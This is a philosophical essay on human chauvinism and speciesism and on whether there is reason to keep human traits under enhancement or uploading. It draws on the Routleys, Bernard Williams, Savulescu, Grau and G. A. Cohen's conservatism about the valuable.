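# Human chauvinism and the value of keeping human traits in future minds

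## What is human chauvinism, and which human traits are in question?

Human chauvinism is treating humans as more important than other beings, or as all that matters, without sufficient justification. Environmental philosophers took up the phrase in the 1970s to criticise how people treat animals, forests and rivers, but it is also relevant to how people may one day change themselves. Suppose a woman of forty can choose from three procedures. A genetic treatment would remove her capacity for envy. Drugs would keep her healthy for a thousand years. A brain scan would produce an upload, a mind that runs on a computer and copies the organisation of a particular human brain. She turns down all three because she would rather stay human. Her neighbour accepts the upload, and she stops speaking to him because she thinks he is no longer one of us.

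The envy case comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) quotes at length a passage in which Cohen asks what he would think of a genetic change that eliminated envy. He answers that he would not want to lose all of humanity's bad features. Many people share this feeling. Whether it is a prejudice depends on what "prejudice" means and on which human traits the woman wants to keep.

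### Chauvinism, speciesism and anthropocentrism

In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), Routley and Routley first define class chauvinism in general. It is "substantially differential, discriminatory, and inferior treatment" of whatever falls outside some class, without sufficient justification. Those who discriminate usually belong to the favoured class, but the Routleys say they need not. For example, an upload who ranked himself below people with bodies for no good reason would also be a human chauvinist.

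The strong form of human chauvinism holds that value and morality concern only humans, so a wombat or a river matters only so far as it serves human purposes. A weaker form, which the Routleys call the Greater Value Thesis, lets non-humans count but invariably ranks humans above them because of their species. The Routleys argue against it in a footnote. If a boat has room for one, and the choice is between Adolf Hitler and a wombat that has lived a decent and kindly life, the thesis obliges the rower to take Hitler. This example mainly counts against the word "invariably", since someone who thinks a human comes first when other things are equal can still choose the wombat. The Routleys aim most of the essay at the strong form, and their arguments do not automatically carry over to milder preferences for humans.

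Human chauvinism is closely related to speciesism. Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist in Oxford, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 by analogy with racism. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised it in *Animal Liberation* (1975), defining it as a prejudice in favour of the interests of one's own species. Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, reports a continuing disagreement over whether speciesism is wrong by definition or whether the word only describes a practice, which would have to be shown to be wrong. In the descriptive sense, which is more useful, speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Critics call that a prejudice, while some defenders, most famously Bernard Williams, accept the label.

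The political theorist Hayward (1997), in *Anthropocentrism*, distinguishes speciesism from human chauvinism differently. For him, speciesism is arbitrary discrimination, as when a person grants that it is wrong to make humans suffer because they are sentient but allows the suffering of other sentient creatures. Evidence can correct this inconsistency. An angler who says that fishing is harmless because fish don't suffer loses that excuse once someone shows that they do. Human chauvinism, in Hayward's account, is a disposition to keep redefining the relevant features so that only humans have them. The chauvinist agrees that arbitrary discrimination is wrong and names some feature that animals lack, then refines its definition to exclude any animal found to have it. Hayward compares this to shifting the goalposts, but he concedes that the charge is hard to prove because honest people refine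 their definitions too.

The Routleys ask whether good reasons support the treatment, while Hayward asks how a person responds to reasons against his position. Someone who mistreats uploads because of an honest mistake about what they are would be a chauvinist in the Routleys' sense but not in Hayward's. The Routleys' sense is better for judging a practice, because the uploads are no better off if the mistake is honest. Hayward's is useful for noticing when an argument has gone wrong.

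Anthropocentrism, or human-centredness, is wider than either, and Hayward thinks part of it is unavoidable because humans have to think as humans. He argues that even an ethic that extends concern to other creatures must use features of human life as its benchmark, because a value unrelated to anything humans already value could not guide anyone's actions. Someone who uses a human benchmark may still conclude that an animal's vital interest comes before a trivial human one. (Hopster uses "moral anthropocentrism" for a much stronger view, that humans and their interests are the only direct source of moral claims. This is the Routleys' strong form, but Hopster's term does not carry their accusation.) The woman of forty is therefore not a chauvinist merely because she can't help picturing a thousand-year life from her own standpoint.

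### What a trait would have to do

One defence of a human-only morality tries to win by definition: words like "right" and "value" simply apply to humans. The Routleys compare this to a club that defends its exclusions by citing its own rulebook. The same device could limit what they call the Moral Club to white men. It also gets the language wrong, since novelists write about the moral claims of intelligent extraterrestrials without contradicting themselves. A defender therefore needs a fact about humans, some characteristic that earns them their place. The Routleys set three conditions for it:

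1. All properly functioning humans have it, including infants and young children.
2. No non-human has it.
3. It explains, without circularity, why moral concern stops at exactly this point, so that beings without it may serve as mere instruments for beings with it.

Rationality is the traditional candidate. A great many humans lack it if it means the ability to do logic, prove theorems and draw conclusions from arguments. If it means solving problems and fitting action to one's goals, many animals have it, some perhaps more plainly than some humans. Neither definition explains why this ability should be the one required. The Routleys ask why it should not be skill at orienteering instead, or the ability to mix concrete, which they consider a more conspicuous feature of modern society than the use of reason.

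The Routleys mark the ability to use and learn language as failing all three conditions. Infants do not yet use language. The claim that some animals can learn one is the most contestable of the marks, but the defender gains little by contesting it. The next item on the Routleys' list, the ability to use and learn *English*, excludes animals but also excludes a large part of humanity. Neither ability meets the condition of explanation, because a creature that cannot describe its pain is still in pain. The Routleys suspect that such criteria come from a privileged class overrating what it happens to be good at.

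The Routleys' full list has more than thirty traits, including a sense of shame, awareness that one will die, the capacity for self-deception and the ability to laugh at oneself. Unlike the rest, love, altruism and moral responsibility are not marked as irrelevant to moral concern. Love and altruism fail because not all humans have them and some animals do, while moral responsibility fails only because not all humans have it. A defender of human chauvinism might therefore appeal to persons instead of humans, meaning beings with capacities such as self-awareness over time, reasoning and autonomy, whatever their species or material. The Routleys answer that this does not rescue human chauvinism, since the class of persons will either include many non-humans or exclude many humans. They are right about that, but a morality centred on persons is a separate position that needs its own reply.

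The strong form of human chauvinism needs a strong justification because it has to show that a trait justifies using everything without it as a tool. Smaller differences in treatment need less justification. Hopster points out that Singer himself never thought dogs should vote, because a dog has no use for a vote.

The same test applies to the upload. If the procedure works as its designers intend, the neighbour can still make plans, carry them out and argue in English, and he can prove theorems if he could before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025) distinguishes a biological use of "human", for members of the species *Homo sapiens*, from a moral use, for members of the moral community. On the biological use, the neighbour is arguably no longer human, in which case rationality, language and even English stop being exclusive to humans on the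 day he first runs. On the moral use, he may well be human, but then the word no longer refers to a species and the defender has given up the point. The Routleys noted that it is logically possible for creatures to be zoologically distinct from humans yet identical to them in every morally relevant respect. Their argument needed only that possibility, but a successful upload would be an actual case.

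The neighbour would be excluded because he lacks a living human body or isn't a member of the species. Both are real differences, but the Routleys deny that being a zoological human can matter morally by itself, and anyone who disagrees needs to explain why it does. Consciousness is a harder case, because copying the organisation of a brain might or might not copy its experiences. If the upload feels nothing, ignoring its supposed feelings isn't chauvinism, because the same reason would apply to a human body that felt nothing. Hayward's point about moving the goalposts applies if the woman makes consciousness her test, receives evidence that would satisfy her about anyone else, and then says that real consciousness requires neurons. Unless she has a theory of the mind that supports this requirement, she seems to have changed her definition to exclude him.

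### Four kinds of human trait

"Staying human" can mean keeping any of several things. The Stanford entry identifies three features that opponents of enhancement most want to preserve: vulnerability, embodiment together with species membership, and sociality. A different division is more useful for the choices discussed here: species membership; the biological body; capacities such as consciousness, love and reasoning; and limitations such as death, forgetting, weakness and envy. Species membership and the biological body are separate categories because genetically altered descendants might form a new species and still have biological bodies.

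The treatment for envy removes one of the woman's limitations without changing her species or body. The thousand-year life also leaves her a living human being, unless the drugs change much more than her ageing. Uploading, by contrast, removes her body and with it her biological membership in the species, but a faithful copy would keep her reasoning, her affections, her envy and her poor memory for names. People who fear or welcome uploading as the end of human weakness are imagining an upload that someone has also improved.

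Bioethicists usually define enhancement as the use of biomedical means to improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Whether a procedure counts as enhancement depends on its use rather than the technique, so surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher and a critic of the more ambitious proposals, calls an enhancement moderate if it improves abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings, and radical if it greatly exceeds those levels. He admits that the boundary may be vague, according to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Pugh and colleagues give an example that falls roughly on this boundary. Edward, whose father died at 72, takes drugs that give him thirty more years and stop him ageing.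 Some people already live about that long, but staying healthy throughout is much more unusual. A lifespan of a thousand years would clearly be radical.

A posthuman is a being that is descended from or made out of humans and has capacities greatly exceeding the human range. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, requires only one capacity to greatly exceed what any current human could attain without new technology, provided that it is general and central. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. By this test, the thousand-year woman is posthuman even if her cognition remains ordinary. Losing her envy would not by itself make her posthuman, since some people already seem to have little of it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentioned that writers sometimes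 class uploading as radical enhancement. But "upload" describes only what a mind runs on, so an upload with ordinary abilities need not be posthuman unless it also stays in working order far longer than a body does.

Capacities and limitations are not always easy to tell apart either. The Stanford entry gives the example of faster reflexes, which could help a military pilot in combat but lead an airline pilot into errors. Envy might be simply a defect, or it might be something that comes with caring how one's life compares with other people's. Whether a limitation does any good has to be judged case by case, and for some limitations, such as forgetting, the question is partly empirical.

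### Four questions

The woman did two things. She refused the procedures, and she cut off her neighbour. A reason for the refusal may be no reason at all for the snub, and much of the confusion about human chauvinism comes from treating the two as one. At least four questions need keeping apart:

- How should people treat the beings that already exist, whatever they are made of?
- Should I stay human?
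- What kinds of beings should people create?
- Should humanity continue?

To accuse someone of chauvinism in the Routleys' sense is to criticise how they treat other beings. The charge concerns moral status, which is how much a being matters for its own sake and the protections this gives it. Moral status is separate from how well a being's life goes. Bostrom, who favours becoming posthuman, assumes for the sake of argument that human and posthuman persons would have the same moral status, and then asks how well their lives would go for them. Someone who dies at fifteen after poverty, isolation and a painful illness has had a worse life than someone who reaches eighty with friends and achievements, but did not matter any less. Similarly, the woman can think her neighbour's new life is a poor one and still owe him everything she owed him before.

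Whether to stay human oneself depends on other considerations. Bostrom grants that it might be good to *be* posthuman without its being good for *us to become* posthuman, and he has to argue for each claim separately. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar objects to becoming posthuman because many of the experiences that matter most to us assume human-level capacities. He argues that we care about Jane Austen's fiction, for instance, because of what we learn from it about human beings, so a radically enhanced future is less valuable to us. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Humanity+ defends the opposing transhumanist view, which favours letting people exceed human limits, and denies that we owe human nature any allegiance. Neither position settles how to treat someone who has chosen differently, and Agar's reason for staying human is not a reason to think less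 of someone who no longer enjoys Austen.

Keeping a trait in a new being is harder to justify than keeping it in oneself. Pugh and colleagues point out that an adult may value her own features, including her flaws, and that forcing an enhancement on her would override this. An unborn child does not yet exist, so she cannot value anything. If the woman wants her future daughter to feel envy too, valuing her own envy is not a good enough reason. She needs an argument about what is good for the child, or about what humans as a group have reason to preserve.

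The survival of humanity is a further question, and some opponents of enhancement treat it as the main one. The bioethicist George Annas, for example, has called for a treaty to protect the human species. The Stanford entry warns against confusing the arrival of a new biological species with the arrival of a new and superior kind of moral agent, and either could happen without the other. The human species could also end without anyone being killed or wanting it to end. If everyone on Earth accepted the upload for good reasons of their own, there would soon be no *Homo sapiens*. Someone could think each of those choices permissible and still think it a loss that everyone had made them.

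## Is it a prejudice to favour humans because they are human?

The Routleys asked anyone who thinks being human matters morally in itself to explain why, but Bernard Williams thought nobody owed them an explanation. *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture he gave at Princeton in 2002, defends what he preferred to call humanism, which is giving human beings special consideration because they are human. He argued that "she's one of us" can be a perfectly good reason for helping someone. The woman of forty reversed this reasoning when she stopped speaking to her uploaded neighbour because he was no longer one of us, and if Williams is right, she may not have needed a better reason.

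### Important to whom?

Williams rejects the old assumption that humans have some definite importance in the scheme of things, whether high or low. Many Renaissance humanists rated that importance high. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched sinners, but he also thought God was deeply concerned with their wretchedness. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell made the same assumption when he dwelt on the vastness of space and the tininess of the earth, because calling humans insignificant to the cosmos still rates their importance. If there is no cosmic point of view, human activities can neither pass nor fail a test of cosmic importance.

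Humans still matter from the human point of view, which is where anyone who discusses the question with other humans has to start. Critics of speciesism sometimes think that people who favour humans must believe humans are more important in an absolute sense. Williams answers that they need only believe humans are more important *to us*, which is hardly surprising.

This step counts against both the strong form of human chauvinism and its critics. Someone can say that humans matter more to her without implying that a wombat matters only as a tool, and others can say the same about themselves. If uploads come to care most about uploads, then uploads will be more important to them, and there will be no cosmic standpoint from which to correct them.

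### The comparison with racism

A critic can still object that "because she's human" has the same form as "because he's white", since both favour someone for belonging to the speaker's own group. Williams replies that the two have worked differently in practice, because few racists or sexists relied on race or sex alone to justify discrimination. Some offered no defence because their companions agreed with them. When they did have to justify themselves, they claimed that black people or women were intellectually and morally weak. These claims at least looked relevant to who should have a job or a vote, but they were false and served to maintain the discrimination.

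People who favour humans do so openly, as when they speak of human rights, and they don't usually give any further reason for the preference. Williams thinks that further reasons wouldn't help them. Humans have literatures and advanced technologies, but he cannot see what that has to do with eating other animals and not one another. Replying that it is simply better for culture and intelligence to flourish would bring back the cosmic scale. Williams raises the same difficulty for Peter Singer, who thinks that killing a human is usually more serious than killing an animal because of capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those capacities should be morally relevant when being human is not. The answer can't just be that people value them, because people also value human beings.

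His example of the preference is a fire. If we are told that human beings are in a burning building, we mobilise as many resources as we can to rescue them, and at that stage we don't need to know anything more about them.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied to Williams at length in 2010, and Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) quotes much of the reply while defending Williams. Savulescu argues that the difference between favouring humans and favouring white people is an accident of history. A racist could treat "he's white" as a basic reason and offer no rationalisation, while a humanist could offer a bad one, such as that humans have souls. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, by Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, adds an explanation of why the two preferences have looked different. As far as anyone knows, only humans can understand the claim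 that someone is a human being, and they benefit from it, so no outsider has yet asked them to justify it. But white men discriminated against people who understood what was happening and could object.

Grau answers that Savulescu mistakes Williams's description for a claim about what must be so. Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, and he admitted that the difference does not prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. Grau thinks it shows only that, for many people, concern for humans is at least as basic as any value they could use to support it, so attempts to support it will usually fail.

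This is a fair reading of Williams, but it means the comparison can't clear humanism of the charge of prejudice. Suppose an employer turns away black applicants, believes nothing false about them, and says only that he prefers his own kind. His preference is racist even though, like the one Williams describes, it doesn't rest on any further reason.

Williams also points to a more useful difference. A white man who thinks the only question about women or people of colour is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they have their own views about how everyone should live together. Williams says that with animals, how we should treat them is the only question there could be. A cow cannot argue its own case, so humans have to act as its trustees. This helps explain what is wrong with the employer, who owes his applicants an answer and has none that they could accept. The difference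 doesn't license cruelty to cows, since trustees have duties. But it distinguishes humanism from racism only as long as no non-human can argue its own case.

### What moves people in the burning building

Pugh and colleagues think that Williams has misunderstood his own example. They suggest that we rush to the fire because we assume that those inside are persons, not because they belong to our species. They test this with a variation, devised by Savulescu, in which we are told that the building contains permanently unconscious human beings. They find the idea of mobilising everything we have much less appealing in this case, and add that if there were time to save only one, we would have a moral reason to save a non-human person rather than a permanently unconscious human. Savulescu also points out that doctors withdraw feeding tubes from patients in a persistent vegetative state, which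 he takes to show that we do not value such lives, although they are human.

The variation shows that being human is not enough by itself to justify an all-out rescue, but being human may still count for something. Patients who will never wake may gain nothing from being rescued, so even someone who cared about them simply as humans might hesitate to risk a firefighter's life for them.

Grau replies that if practices reveal what people value, we should consider all of them. His main example comes from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out in 1978 that we don't eat our dead. A corpse cannot reason or suffer, yet people who eat pork would be appalled at the idea of eating one. Grau also cites Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that a human child has a right to learn language, while even a chimpanzee capable of learning one has no such right. The capacities that the corpse or the child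 has now don't easily explain either attitude.

Some experimental evidence also supports Grau. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people faced dilemmas between saving a human and saving a chimpanzee, with the cognitive capacity of each varied. The participants consistently put the human first, whatever the capacities. This counts against Savulescu's claim that people really care about the capacities, but it doesn't show that the participants were right. A similar survey in a racist society would presumably have found a strong preference for one race.

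The philosopher Jeff McMahan defends "moral individualism", the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics rather than on the group it belongs to. His paper *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005) argues that neither species membership nor sharing in a human form of life is enough to give someone a higher moral status than any animal. In a passage about Diamond's example that Grau quotes, McMahan admits that a moral individualist would find it hard to justify the different ways we treat dead humans and dead animals. He then asks whether this is a reason to doubt the theory or the practices. Diamond's example is strong evidence that people care about humanity as such, but it does not settle that question.

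In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Pugh and colleagues accept that someone who could save either a human person or a benevolent extraterrestrial might permissibly choose the human. They justify this by humanity's shared history rather than by treating being human as a basic reason, as Williams does, and they think this history serves mainly as a tie-breaker between persons. Grau claims only that being human is one legitimate moral consideration among others. He does not say how much it counts, and he allows that an animal could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

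### Which idea of "human"?

Favouring human beings also doesn't settle what counts as a human being. Williams did not think it committed anyone to opposing abortion, because a human embryo may not yet be a human being. He liked Jonathan Glover's remark that a man promised a chicken dinner could complain if he got an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

Savulescu most often objects that species membership is arbitrary. Biologists define a species by something like the ability to interbreed or chromosomal structure, and he sees no moral significance in either. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, so he concludes that species cannot be what matters to us.

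Grau agrees that we wouldn't be bothered, but he thinks this is because we would still regard the silicon people as human. The word "human" has an everyday meaning that is older than genetics. It refers to the kind of creature we are, and it carries evaluations that no taxonomist would include. Diamond and Raimond Gaita use the concept this way. Williams says that "human being" means an animal of our species, so Grau has to read "species" in its everyday sense too. That seems reasonable, since Williams's essay makes no use of genetics.

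This reply answers the objection that species membership is arbitrary, but it makes Williams's argument less useful to the woman of forty. If silicon people are human, she cannot exclude her neighbour just because he runs on silicon. She might say that he no longer has a living body, while the people in Savulescu's example look and live as we do. That difference matters under the everyday concept of a human, but so do his memories, his jokes and his quarrels with his sister. She would have to consider how he lives and how people respond to him. She would also have to be careful not to adjust the concept in her own favour, as Hayward accused human chauvinists of doing, which is easy when a concept already contains evaluations.

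### The ideal observer

Singer answers Williams's question about capacities by saying that persons can suffer in special ways, and that suffering is bad whoever experiences it. To correct for bias, utilitarians often imagine an ideal observer who knows everything and is equally concerned about all suffering. Ordinary sympathy weakens with distance in place, family, nation or species, so the observer is supposed to show us what we would care about if we were less parochial.

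One of Williams's two objections is that the observer would notice the enormous amount of suffering that animals inflict on each other, which would seem to mean that we should police nature. Utilitarians say this would be an inefficient use of our time, but Williams thinks the idea is crazy for a deeper reason, that it misrepresents our relations to nature. But Grau reports that McMahan has written that he is inclined to think we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.

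Williams also objects that an observer who took on every creature's pain as vividly as her own, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable. He thinks that if we had an adequate idea of that experience and acted on it, we would annihilate the planet. He concludes that caring unequally is "a condition of our existence and our sanity", not a prejudice. He says it is no accident that we use the word "humane" for extending our sympathies to animals, which we can and should do, but as humans.

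Singer and Savulescu both reply that this observer notices only suffering, and that one who also noticed happiness would have no reason to destroy a world in which most lives were worth living. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation to anyone who took on all the pain. He compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would create a world of happy people if it required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says he wouldn't.

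Grau may be right about a human in the observer's place, but equal concern doesn't require equal feeling. A hospital manager who divides a budget between wards can give each patient's pain the same weight without feeling any of it, and will probably do the job better that way. The New York Review of Books (2010), in a review of Singer's exchanges with Williams and other critics, explains that Singer's "point of view of the universe" is only a metaphor for the human capacity for impartial concern. In the weakest part of his essay, Williams gives a good argument against trying to feel everything, but not against trying to take everything into account.

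Singer still needs an argument that giving human pain more weight is a prejudice. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, quoted in BioEdge (2025), asks what that argument is supposed to be. He adds that it would be hard to support a moral line between sentient and non-sentient beings with anything but intuition. If he is right, concern for suffering and concern for humans may both rest on intuitions that have no further justification.

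Savulescu thinks concern for suffering has a firmer basis. He says the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Williams denied that there are reasons of this kind. He held that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what already motivates her could lead her to decide to do it. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care about them.

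Grau thinks this is a caricature. The starting point includes loyalties, emotional reactions and projects as well as desires, and deliberation can change them, so indifferent parents may well have reasons to care, even if they haven't recognised them yet. Grau says Tatiana Patrone defends Williams on this point in more detail. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) concludes that there is "nothing obviously wrong" with being a speciesist, a weaker claim than that speciesism is right.

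The dispute about whether all reasons depend on what we care about matters less than the space it takes up suggests. Grau points out that if some reasons don't, one of them might be a reason to care about humanity. And Williams's own view doesn't automatically protect humanism, because a racist could also reason from his own loyalties. Many racists would have to give up their attitude if they reasoned from true beliefs, but the employer who believes nothing false might not have to.

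### Two kinds of visitor

Williams ends by imagining intelligent visitors from space who live by rules and can communicate with us. If they come to kill us, the case is easy and we defend ourselves. He considers two kinds of peaceful visitor who would be harder to deal with.

The first visitors are benevolent but disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live very closely with us. A philosopher might say that their benevolence matters morally and their appearance doesn't. But suppose they also want, in their gentle way, to make the whole world more disgusting by our standards. Williams points out that even if they shared all our universal moral principles, those principles might not tell us how to live together. It might be best to agree not to attack each other and keep our distance. This seems right, and it shows that we can refuse to share a life with someone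 without thinking he matters less. But it doesn't help the woman much, because her neighbour only wants to be on speaking terms, not to change her world.

The other visitors are moderately good-looking, kind and reasonable, and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural autonomy or species self-assertion leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects that some humans would collaborate and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". The resisters would make an ethical appeal to loyalty, much as Basque separatists do, but on behalf of a species instead of a people. He thinks we already rely on this loyalty whenever we help someone because she is human. We never have to state it because no other creature can appeal to its own species in reply.

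In a more extreme version of the case, Williams supposes that the visitors decide our prejudices are incurable, and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. The collaborators have promised to set aside every merely human bias. If they are reluctant to be removed, how can they be sure that their reluctance isn't another such bias? Williams says the only question left is whose side you are on.

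Singer, whom Grau quotes, says he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could decide there was no alternative to removing us, but says that if it were so, we should reject the tribal instinct to resist. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resistance even where morality did not. Grau respects Singer's candour but complains that Savulescu has changed the subject, since Williams wanted to know whether someone with a universal morality could justify resistance *morally*.

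I̶t̶ seems that such a person often could, because the visitors never asked for our consent.

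## Can there be reason to keep human nature when something better is on offer?

Suppose that Williams's well-meaning visitors do ask for our consent, and that anyone who accepts their offer will become kinder, cleverer and happier, with no hidden drawbacks. A person who refuses can no longer object that the visitors are forcing her or that the improvement isn't real. She has to claim that there is reason to keep what we have even though something better could replace it.

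### Human nature as valuable in itself

Bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to change human nature, usually say that human nature has great value in itself. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) quotes two well-known statements of this view. Francis Fukuyama warned against disrupting "the unity or continuity of human nature", and the President's Council on Bioethics, which Leon Kass chaired, feared that people would get superior results "only by compromising our humanity". Jürgen Habermas, who is not on the political right, shares the worry.

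The standard reply is to ask why these traits in particular should be valuable. Evolution kept whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. Under other pressures we would have had a different nature, and nothing suggests that ours is the best possible one. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* points out that defending human nature is awkward for many political conservatives, because they think people are incurably selfish and fallible. They can argue instead that flawed creatures will probably make a mess of redesigning themselves. That is a good reason to distrust any actual offer, but not a reason to refuse one that we have assumed to be sound.

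Blind evolution also produced reasoning and affection, and people don't value them less because of that origin. But if affection is valuable, it would be just as valuable in a creature with a different nature, and more of it might be even better. So if a bioconservative defends human nature by listing its good traits, her opponents can reply that those traits could be improved.

### Cohen's college

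*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. The argument therefore doesn't require human nature to be better than the alternatives. Cohen was a lifelong socialist, and this bias has little to do with party politics.

His example is a college that exists to give undergraduates an excellent education. Some new professors want to admit doctoral students, because this would improve the undergraduates' education. A long-standing professor can grant this and still reply that teaching only undergraduates is part of what the college is, and that its members may legitimately want to preserve its identity. He can add that the college is a valuable social creation, which gives even outsiders a reason to preserve it.

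The professor's two points correspond to two ways of valuing a thing. Something has personal value for a person because of her own relation to it. A bride may keep her wedding dress for this reason, though she could buy a finer one. An existing valuable thing has particular value as the specific thing it is, and not merely for how much beauty or usefulness it has.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* illustrates particular value with Michelangelo's *David*. In its example, he carves the *David* from a uniquely rare material and then realises that he could have used it for an even better statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, he shouldn't destroy the *David* to make the *Eve*. In a variation, there is enough material left over for the *Eve*, but as soon as he finishes it he thinks of a still better statue, which would require destroying the *Eve*. Destroying a statue that is a few minutes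 old seems much less bad, although it already exists just as the *David* does. Pugh and colleagues conclude that a shared history accounts for much of the reason to preserve things in such cases, and that personal value usually gives stronger reasons than particular value.

Cohen thinks that humans have both kinds of value. He suspects he is reluctant to lose all our bad features partly because they belong to "the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures" we cherish. He says we also have reason to preserve human beings because "they are us". He can admit that people without envy would be better, just as the professor can admit that doctoral students would improve the teaching. He also has an answer to the point about blind evolution. We have reason to preserve our nature because it exists and is ours, however it came about, and if evolution had given us a different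 nature, we would have had reason to preserve that one instead.

Strictly speaking, though, only particular people exist, and the people of the next century are not yet among them, so it is unclear how particular value could be a reason to give them one nature rather than another. The college example suggests an answer, because the college outlasts all its students, and the professor can want students who are not yet born to find the same college. To use this answer, the conservative has to treat humanity as something like an institution, with an identity that survives some changes and not others.

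Cohen never said how much weight his conservative reason has. *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), a blog post about a draft of his essay, quotes him as saying that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. He did think that a large enough gain could outweigh this reason, though we should still lament what we lost. He also thought that justice always outweighs it, and Pugh and colleagues use this against him. Cohen was a luck egalitarian, so he wanted to stop brute luck from deciding how well off people are. Inborn talent is brute luck, so his idea of justice might require genetic enhancement for people born with less talent. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, also thinks that Cohen's luck egalitarianism is at odds with his appreciation of the world as we find it. Anyone who wants to use Cohen's conservatism against enhancement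 may have to give up his view of justice.

### Why should what exists come first?

Cohen justifies conservatism by arguing that if we destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, we treat the first as a mere vessel for beauty. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but he denies that conservatism follows. Suppose you own a dress that you value because it was Princess Diana's, and you lose it while acquiring another of hers. You needn't have treated the first dress as a mere means, yet it isn't obvious that you have any special reason for regret. We also have no reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one could replace it.

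Nebel's other objection concerns things we have already lost. If All Souls College, which Cohen loved, had just turned itself into a Christian rock record label, Cohen would surely have wanted to change it back, but his principle protects whatever valuable thing exists now. The same difficulty arises for human nature. Suppose the visitors removed envy from everyone last week and could restore it tomorrow. If the people without envy are valuable too, Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep them as they are. Quigley (2024) reports in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that Cohen accepted this kind of result but regarded it as a shortcoming.

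Several philosophers have tried to give conservatism a better foundation. Samuel Scheffler bases it on our attitudes. He argues that part of valuing something is seeing yourself as having reason to preserve it, and that you do have that reason if the thing is worth valuing. Nebel, discussing this view, imagines people losing the capacity for sexual pleasure but gaining a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure. We could reasonably regret the loss, he says, even if everyone felt better overall. That seems right, and it shows how someone can be attached to a human capacity without thinking it the best one possible. But Nebel thinks we also have reason to preserve some things nobody values, such as an unvisited wilderness, and Scheffler's view doesn't give us one.

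Nebel's own proposal is about things worth caring about for their own sakes, which certainly include people. We have reason to preserve such a thing when, and because, this is good *for it*. This explains why a replacement doesn't make up for the loss. If I die and a happier person takes my place, her happiness doesn't benefit me, and she would have been no worse off if she had never existed.

His principle is a convincing defence of human beings, but a much weaker defence of human nature. If losing her envy would be good for the woman of forty, the principle gives her no reason to keep it. A bioconservative would have to say that humanity itself is worth caring about for its own sake, as Nebel is inclined to say of ecosystems and works of art, and that losing envy would be bad for humanity. The second claim is hard to defend once we have granted that people without envy would be better.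 *Warrants to conserve* instead proposes that certain ordinary properties of a thing, or the value that rests on them, directly warrant conserving it. To apply this to human nature, we again have to ask which properties those are.

Quigley relies on psychology instead. We become attached to the things that make up our lives, and losing them hurts. He thinks some readiness to form such attachments is justified by Cohen's third and least developed idea, that we must accept some things as given. For instance, someone who is always looking for a better spouse, even successfully, may well have a less happy life than someone who is content with the one he has. Attachment also fades slowly after a loss, which explains why we might want to restore what we lost last week.

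This defence seems to me the most believable, partly because it is the most modest. Quigley says it is compatible with a sophisticated way of maximising value, so even Cohen's opponents could accept it. But attachment, too, is a better reason to keep one's own envy than to pass it on to a daughter.

O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022), argues that Cohen's examples don't favour his conservative thesis over ordinary views of value, but that a case of "mirrored histories", meant to isolate the pure conservative idea, may. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until something destroys it at a certain moment. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, so anyone who prefers the second history seems to think that destruction is bad in itself. Quigley doubts that such an abstract preference could explain why,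 as Cohen claimed, every sane person is conservative to some degree. It would also be a weak basis for a policy on genetic treatment.

Pugh and colleagues worry that Cohen's conservatism may be just status quo bias, a preference for the way things are only because they are that way. They therefore look for a more familiar foundation.

### Partiality for humanity

Suppose your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers on the other, and you have time to reach only one side. Most people think you may save your brother. But you couldn't justify saving one stranger instead of two by saying that the one was of your own race. Partiality means giving extra weight to those with whom one has a special relationship, and anyone who defends it has to explain which relationships justify it.

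Thomas Hurka bases loyalty to one's nation on the good that its people have produced together and the history they have shared. Former SS soldiers have a shared history, but it is an evil one and doesn't justify partiality between them. A clone of a man's wife could have all her good qualities but would have no history with him. Most citizens of a large country never meet, so they share a history only loosely, but they can still do a great deal of good together, for example by creating a national health service. Hurka thinks this can justify some partiality between them, though it gives weaker reasons than a close relationship that does comparable good.

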